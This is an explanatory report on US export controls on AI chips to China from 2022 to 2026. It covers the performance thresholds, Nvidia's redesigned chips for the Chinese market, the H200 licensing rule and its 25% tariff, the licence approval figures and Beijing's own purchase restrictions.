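# US export controls on AI chips to China: what they restrict, what gets through, and what would change if they tightened or collapsed

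## What do the controls restrict, and why chips?

US export controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, require companies to get a US government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to China, or to Chinese companies elsewhere. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The Californian company Nvidia designs the best-known ones and releases them in generations: Hopper (the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20), then Blackwell (the B200 and B300), then Rubin. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and limits how fast data reaches it.

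The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which it has often tightened and loosened. In January 2026 it opened a path for H200 sales to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts what Chinese companies can do remotely with chips in other countries.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for multiplying them with an input. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Inference is the use of the finished model, which generates its answer one token at a time while the parameters stay fixed.

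A common rule of thumb is that a model needs six operations per parameter per token in training and two in inference. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is modest by the standards of late 2026, therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take about 500 years on one chip and about 18 days on 10,000.

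That is only true if the ten thousand chips work as one machine. After every small step of training, they exchange their corrections to the model, and all wait until the exchange finishes, so slow links between chips leave expensive processors idle.

Memory matters most in inference. To generate one token for one user, the hardware has to read essentially every parameter from memory. At one byte each, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes. An H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, so that user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Operators get around this by serving many users with each read, which makes arithmetic speed matter again until long conversations fill up the memory. SIA (2025), the trade association of the US chip industry, describes computing, memory and networking together as the backbone of AI, a description that has a technical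 basis even if it also serves the industry's lobbying. A chip can be strong in one of these and weak in another, so the activity that suffers depends on which one a regulator limits.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Developers now improve models by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training.

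### Why chips, and not data or people?

A developer of advanced models needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled staff. Computing power is easier to restrict than the others because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. Someone has to manufacture each chip, a customs officer can in principle count it, and two laboratories cannot both use its full capacity at the same time. Data, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, and algorithms are published in papers or known to staff, who can move to another employer or country.

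Very few firms can do the manufacturing. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips but have no factories to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the HBM. TSMC prints the finest layers of a chip with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) adds that HBM is in short supply, as is the capacity to package finished chips.

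A regulator can impose controls at each of these narrow points, and BIS has done so at most of them. The text in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, requires a licence to send China any lithography scanner with a light source of a wavelength below 193 nanometres. That includes ASML's best machines, which use 13.5 nanometres. In December 2024 BIS added certain HBM to the controls, calling it "important for advanced computing". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule of November 2026 puts new duties on foundries (the factories that make chips to other firms' designs), on the companies that package the chips and on the designers.

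All this makes chips easier to control than the alternatives, but still not easy. An H100 card sells for tens of thousands of dollars and fits in hand luggage, and an engineer in Shanghai can remotely use one in Malaysia.

AI capability can also reach China without any chips crossing the border. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published, and nobody can recall it after release. Another route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives a developer some of the capability that another company used its computing power to produce, but it requires querying that company's model many times.

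### How an export control works

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover commercial goods with possible military uses. The EAR contain a list of controlled items, each with a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and how the recipient will use it.

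To export a chip that requires a licence, a company applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies. In practice, the outcome depends on the standard they apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China into case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. A licence is still required, and stronger chips such as the B200 remain under the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

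Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review (2026) counts 22, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS names Macau separately in its chip rules, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. Since October 2023 the chip controls have also applied to companies located elsewhere if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, so a data centre in Europe with such a parent needs the same permission as one in Beijing.

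The Entity List names particular companies, institutes and people. Suppliers need a licence to send them goods that other buyers might receive without one. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries making those designers' chips then needed a BIS licence before delivering the chips to them.

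A factory in Taiwan may need US permission to export its chips because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines, and nearly all chip designers use American design software. The October 2022 controls created two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened the version attached to the Entity List, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes.

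A distributor in Singapore needs a US licence to sell a server with eight H100s to a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. This is true even if TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, another firm built the server in Mexico, neither the buyer nor the seller is American, and the goods never entered the United States. The chips fall under US controls because they are a direct product of American technology, and building them into a foreign server doesn't change that. The sale needs a licence because the buyer's parent is headquartered in China, and BIS would presumably refuse it.

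Several of the controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden buyer or use. Under the EAR, this includes being aware that such a buyer or use is highly probable, so a distributor that deliberately avoids asking questions is not protected, at least on paper.

BIS also tends to put rules into effect before consulting the public. Most of the big chip rules have been interim final rules, which take effect at or soon after publication, while the public still has weeks to comment. Companies complained about this in 2022, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile.

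### Total processing performance and performance density

The rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an uncontrolled one. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Manufacturers' data sheets already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the calculation is the advertised peak speed times the bit length. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast but the product is the same, which is why the formula includes bit length. If the products differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

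The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the limits, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Both chips use the same 814 square millimetres of silicon, but much of the H20's is switched off. The H100's density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4, and the H20's is 2.9.

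BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| Category | A chip belongs here if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, less powerful but still useful for training | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

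The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20 was evidently designed to fall just outside both categories. Its TPP is 32 points short of the lower category's 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which it would still have been controlled.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by buying what BIS called "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but a buyer of all four would have the same computing power as before. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would still fall in the top category. If the H100 were cut into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,583, which is under the floor of 1,600, and neither test would restrict it. But the buyer would then have ten times as many parts to link together,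 and performance is lost in the links.

The table below uses National Law Review's approximate TPP values for all chips except the H20. The memory figures are Nvidia's own, rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8 |
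| B300 | 54,000 | 11.3 | 8 |

The last column shows the weakness of TPP, which measures only peak arithmetic performance. A training run that takes 10,000 H100s 18 days would take 10,000 H20s about four months. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so in the single-user case above, where memory limits speed, it could generate about 57 tokens a second, compared with the H100's 48. The 2023 thresholds therefore kept the H100 out of China but let in the H20, a good inference chip. That seemed a reasonable compromise when training was the main concern, but less so once reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference, became important. The US government also began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and the January 2026 rule limits both TPP, to 21,000, and memory bandwidth, to 6,500 gigabytes a second.

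One advantage of TPP is that it can be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 B200s are enough to exceed that threshold.

### What the controls are for

The government has given several reasons, and they are not the same reason.

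The oldest reason for the controls is military. BIS wrote in 2023 that the original controls restricted exports that would advance "China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". It was also concerned about chips that can "train frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time. BIS's examples of military uses included target recognition, cyber attacks and hypersonic missile guidance. The reference to surveillance brings in human rights, and BIS explicitly cited human rights abuses when it announced the first rule in October 2022.

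In its January 2026 rule, BIS instead justified easier sales by the need to "ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". By November the stated purpose was again denial. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the rule as aiming to stop certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against the United States.

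How to judge whether the policy works depends on its aim. If the aim is to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, the measure is whether the Chinese military can get the computing power it needs. Many of the uses on BIS's list could require only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, so a modest amount of smuggling would defeat the policy even if China's leading companies fell years behind. If the aim is to slow Chinese frontier AI, the measure is how long Chinese models take to reach the capability of earlier frontier models. A few thousand smuggled chips would barely change that lag, but a few hundred thousand would change it a lot.

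The controls are least suited to limiting surveillance. Recognising faces in camera footage only requires running small models, which chips far below any of the thresholds can do. China's lag could therefore double without noticeably changing the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

American leadership is the aim most open to interpretation, since it can be measured by the quality of US models, by the share of the world's computing power in US hands, or by how many countries build on Nvidia's chips. By that last measure, a sale to China counts as a success. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American companies left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

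People with different goals would judge a licensed shipment of 50,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company differently. Someone who cares about Nvidia's market share would welcome it. Someone who cares about how far China lags in AI would want to know how many chips the company already had and what it planned to train. Someone who cares about the People's Liberation Army would ask who else could use the chips.

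## How did the rules develop from 2022 to 2025?

The US government imposed the first restriction by letter on 26 August 2022, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. In October BIS replaced the letter with a general rule, and within weeks Nvidia had a chip that fell just outside it. Nvidia did the same after the October 2023 rule, and again in 2025.

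### October 2022 and the A800 and H800

Under the rule of 7 October 2022, BIS required a licence for a chip only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and also had a TPP of at least 4,800. For both measures, BIS used the highest value the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure. BIS adopted the name TPP a year later.

The rule's example of a chip at the limit performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The A100 performs 312 trillion, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both the performance and link-speed limits to cover the A100.

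The link threshold made some sense for large training runs, which depend on fast links. But the rule restricted a chip only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia only had to get under one. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 but with the same memory bandwidth and the same performance in the operations AI uses. Its TPP was still more than three times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal to export.

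The slower links did reduce performance for Chinese buyers. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips in a server pass partial results to each other many times in each step, and at 400 gigabytes a second they wait longer for those results. Engineers can recover much of that time by dividing the model so that less data moves, or by transferring data while the chips calculate. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that chips outside the first thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

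### October 2023 and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in the top category, and new density thresholds covered smaller chips that a buyer might combine. The A100 seems to have been the model for the density threshold too, since its density is 6.04 and the threshold was 5.92. The A800 and H800 both fell into the top category. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its most powerful chips immediately. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy A800s for about eleven months.

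Sellers could still ship chips in the lower category to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. The rule did not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was slightly above that limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

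BIS also extended the licence requirement to around 40 more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It did so because it had learned from press and other public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Applications for those countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS also asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for remote customers.

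Nvidia responded with the H20, whose arithmetic performance it had cut to fit under the TPP and density thresholds. The 2023 rule no longer limited link speed, so the H20 got the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's speed. Nothing limited memory either, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it faster.

### Memory, and a licence for the whole world

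In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only when it is sold separately. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule mostly about chipmaking tools, controls HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. The memory chips on a gaming card deliver less than 1. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS based the limit on density for the same reason it had done so for processors.

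The rule targeted China's own AI chips, which at the time relied on imported HBM. From the end of 2024, a Chinese chip designer could not import HBM without a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. The rule does not count HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, because the controls on the processor apply instead, so a Chinese internet company could still buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of HBM.

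The next rule was much broader. BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the top category of AI chips and on the non-public weights, or parameters, of certain models.

How much that mattered to a buyer depended on its country:

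- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count towards it. Cloud companies that BIS had approved could build outside the cap, but an American one had to keep at least half its controlled computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one of these countries.
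- China and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, remained under a presumption of denial.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a month of computing on 100,000 H100s. It did not cover open-weight models. Controlling weights follows from controlling chips because anyone who obtains the weights has the result of the training run without needing the chips used for it.

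Supporters saw the caps as a way to stop smuggling through third countries and to keep the largest data centres under friendly control. The European Commission objected that the rule split the EU, because it capped Poland and Portugal but not France. Nvidia objected that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. That objection depends partly on supply, because capped countries could hardly have switched to Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, if it had few to export in 2025.

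Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains. Although the change of president left the rule's future in doubt, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised clients to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would also motivate the Trump administration. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. It said the rule burdened American companies and had insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The 2023 licence requirements stayed in place, and the administration began negotiating large chip sales directly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

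### April 2025: the government restricts the H20

By then the administration had already tightened the rules for China. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It does not depend on a chip's TPP. Earlier limits on AI chips had not covered memory bandwidth, the main thing Nvidia had improved in the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

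Nvidia again designed a chip to comply with the rules. The RTX Pro 6000D used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and its bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the government limit of 1,400 given in press reports.

| Rule | Threshold | Caught | Designed in response | TPP of new chip | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Link speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
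| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes per second | A100 | A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| October 2022 | Same | H100 | H800 | 15,832 | 3.4 | 400 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP with high density | A800, H800 | H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| December 2024 | Memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | HBM sold separately | None | – | – | – |
| January 2025, never enforced | Top-category chips, worldwide | H100 and stronger chips for most countries | None | – | – | – |
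| April 2025 | The H20's memory or link bandwidth | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | – | 1.4 | – |

The H20 has twice the memory bandwidth of the A800 but only about half its TPP. The lower TPP makes it a poor chip for conventional training, which depends mostly on arithmetic. A buyer would need 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and they would use about 3.8 times as much electricity. The extra chips would also have to exchange data with each other.

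Inference is different because the chip has to keep rereading its memory. That memory holds the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. One read of the parameters can serve many users, but each user has a separate cache. In a typical model with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per value, so ten thousand tokens need 1.6 gigabytes.

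Suppose a model's parameters occupy 70 gigabytes. An H100 has 10 gigabytes of memory left, enough for six users with 10,000 tokens each, while an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 15. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their memory once and generate one more token for every user. The H100 therefore produces about 250 tokens a second in total and the H20 about 630.

This example favors the H20 because the model barely fits on one H100. When the model is spread over a server of eight chips, the H100s have plenty of spare memory, and the H20s' slower arithmetic begins to limit them. The two servers then perform about equally, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20 is also slow to read a long prompt, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together and arithmetic speed sets the limit. A 10,000-token prompt would take an H20 at least 4.7 seconds and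 an H100 about 0.7.

When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, most chatbots answered a question directly, often in a few hundred tokens. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The H20 does well at generating such long outputs. Reinforcement learning for these models also requires generating many of them, so a chip that BIS had allowed as unsuited to training became useful for part of the training process.

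The government's official reason for the licence requirement was different. According to Nvidia, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The October 2022 rule had restricted supplies for any computer in China capable of 200 thousand trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a few large houses. About 4,500 H20s would reach that threshold. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that accused Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, of "very likely" breaching this rule by installing H20s in a facility used for training. The group made a similar accusation about DeepSeek. These were allegations, but they point to a weakness in the rule. Chips could be legal to sell individually but illegal to assemble in large numbers, and the seller might never see where the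 chips were installed.

The government granted no H20 licences until the summer, and Fortune (2025) called the requirement a ban, though formally it was not one. Nvidia had warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, but its quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025) show a charge of $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. Before the requirement took effect, it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. In the next quarter a customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, had doubted that Nvidia could sell so weak a chip anywhere but China, so he was at least partly wrong.

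### The H20 returns

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised it H20 licences. Fortune (2025), which dates the reversal to late July, describes it as part of a trade truce with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and arguing that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A group of former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 would speed up China's frontier AI. Both sides could cite the chip's specifications, because the H20 ranks low by TPP but close to the top of the Hopper generation for generating long answers.

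In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. This was odd for a security control, because a payment would not make the chips any less dangerous, and it was unclear why they needed a licence if they were harmless. The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

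China then discouraged its own companies from buying. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, including ways to track or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied building these into the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D as well. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025.

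## What happened when Washington allowed H200 sales?

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and Chinese companies had bought few H20s after that chip returned to the market in the summer. The H200 decision is therefore the only real test of loosening the controls so far. Over the following year BIS licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps a tenth of them reached Chinese customers.

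According to The Japan News' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025), Nvidia told Chinese clients in December that it would ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock before the Lunar New Year. The first sizeable deliveries did not come until August.

### The rule of January 2026

Under the rule that took effect on 15 January, the H200 and similar chips get case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

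The first is the technical ceiling of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. BIS seems to have set it just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 is well below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

Nvidia could not easily design a new chip to fit the rule, as it had with the A800 and the H20. BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also capped sales to China at 50% of what the exporter had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The cap applies to each model separately, so a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero.

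The cap is still generous, because it is based on every unit sold in the United States since the model's launch. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, put the initial limit at about 900,000 H200-equivalents and projected that it would grow by 150,000 a quarter at first. CNAS (2026), another think tank, estimated nearly the same limit and calculated that it was more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year.

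The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that American customers need. Nvidia said its licensed sales would not affect American supply. But TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a strict reading would have barred Nvidia from making new H200s for China while Americans were waiting for Blackwells, and BIS evidently read the requirement less strictly.

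Several conditions concern the buyer:

- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to anyone on the Entity List, and none of these may use them remotely.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model.

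Finally, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Testing doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

The looser policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent directly from Taiwan and for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Tencent could therefore get H200s for Shanghai more easily than for Malaysia, even though the chips would have been easier for American officials to inspect in Malaysia.

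Critics doubted that BIS could enforce the safeguards. CNAS called them "almost entirely unenforceable", and McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, said the same and called the policy strategically incoherent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes the narrower point that American officials have little leverage once both the chips and their users are in China. That objection is strong against the conditions on remote access and model weights, which matter only after delivery, but weaker against the technical ceiling and the volume cap, which BIS can check against Nvidia's records before anything ships. BIS can also refuse a buyer's next licence, but that possibility deters only buyers that expect to get one.

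### The 25% charge

The rule does not mention the 25%, though press accounts often list it among the rule's conditions, as Eastland and Ford do in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

The charge is an import tariff, which is meant to avoid the constitutional problem with the 15% arrangement for the H20. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule requires each chip to be tested in an American laboratory before it goes to China. Nvidia could otherwise have shipped the chips there directly, but now they have to enter the United States first, where the government can tax them. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, and exempted chips meant for use in the United States.

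*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* suggests that someone may still challenge the tariff in court. A tariff that falls mainly on goods about to leave the country looks a lot like an export tax. The essay also cites an IAPS estimate that the tariff would raise $6.5 billion, or about 0.13% of US tax revenue. The tariff would have raised at most $600 million on the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter to October.

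Trump said the money from the charge would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (quoted in HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*). None of these is a security purpose, so the charge is as odd a security control as the 15% was.

### What BIS licensed

Export licence data is normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the data for December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved about 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the approvals for four companies, and Eastland and Ford compare those approvals with what the companies wanted. The row for other buyers is what remains after subtracting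 the four companies from the total.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | about 2,250,000 | about 607,000 |
| Total | 3.4 million | about 879,000 |

The four named companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips. The document does not list which chips each company applied for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the approvals included the H200 and the MI325X. An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so if all the licensed chips were H200s, they would equal 879,000 H100-equivalents.

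All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of businesses that it accuses of aiding China's military. Only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list, and added them again in June. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and the January rule's ban on military users uses a separate definition, so BIS could license Tencent without breaking its own rule. The Pentagon's view evidently had little influence on the decisions, since Tencent received everything it asked for, while Alibaba, which was not formally on the list, received 8%.

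Chris McGuire, a former White House official whose criticism of the rule is quoted above, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the approvals raise doubts about "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

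In December a further complaint emerged from closed-door questioning of Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a summary of the questioning by Mast's committee. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed sales conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. They sent edits, and Teter presented their position on a call with US agencies, at Kessler's request. The conditions were meant to restrain these same companies, though regulators routinely consult the companies they regulate, and some of the conditions needed the buyers' cooperation to work. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes.

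Nvidia said of the licensing data that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with the law. BIS did not respond to Eastland and Ford's request for comment. In January, Kessler had defended the policy, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

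The data fit either account. Careful vetting could explain why BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but so could the 50% cap. Requests came to roughly three times any published estimate of that cap, so BIS would have had to turn most of them down even if it had not examined a single buyer. Nvidia's complaint about delay has some support. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that long security reviews, along with Chinese hesitation, led Nvidia to pause H200 production until March. But a slow review is not necessarily a thorough one, and settling the question would require seeing what BIS asked about each buyer.

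### Why Beijing restricted the chips

The Chinese government moved to limit H200 purchases before BIS published its rule. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025, and one proposal was to make companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. According to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the government then told customs to block H200s and warned technology companies not to buy them unless necessary.

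China relaxed this position in the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* recounts a July report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission for limited quantities. The chips were meant for training, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000. The government wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

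Beijing imposed the restrictions partly because it feared depending on a supplier that the US government could cut off. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would have to assume that US policy could change again. Lutnick's public argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

The other reason was to protect Chinese chipmakers, which need large orders to pay for better products and would lose many of those orders to Nvidia if companies could choose freely. Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200, especially when it runs Nvidia's software, and the difference matters most in large training runs. Inference, or running finished models, is easier to move to weaker chips and can provide a lot of steady demand. By admitting H200s only for training, Beijing could help its AI developers where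 they most needed it and keep much of the market for its chipmakers.

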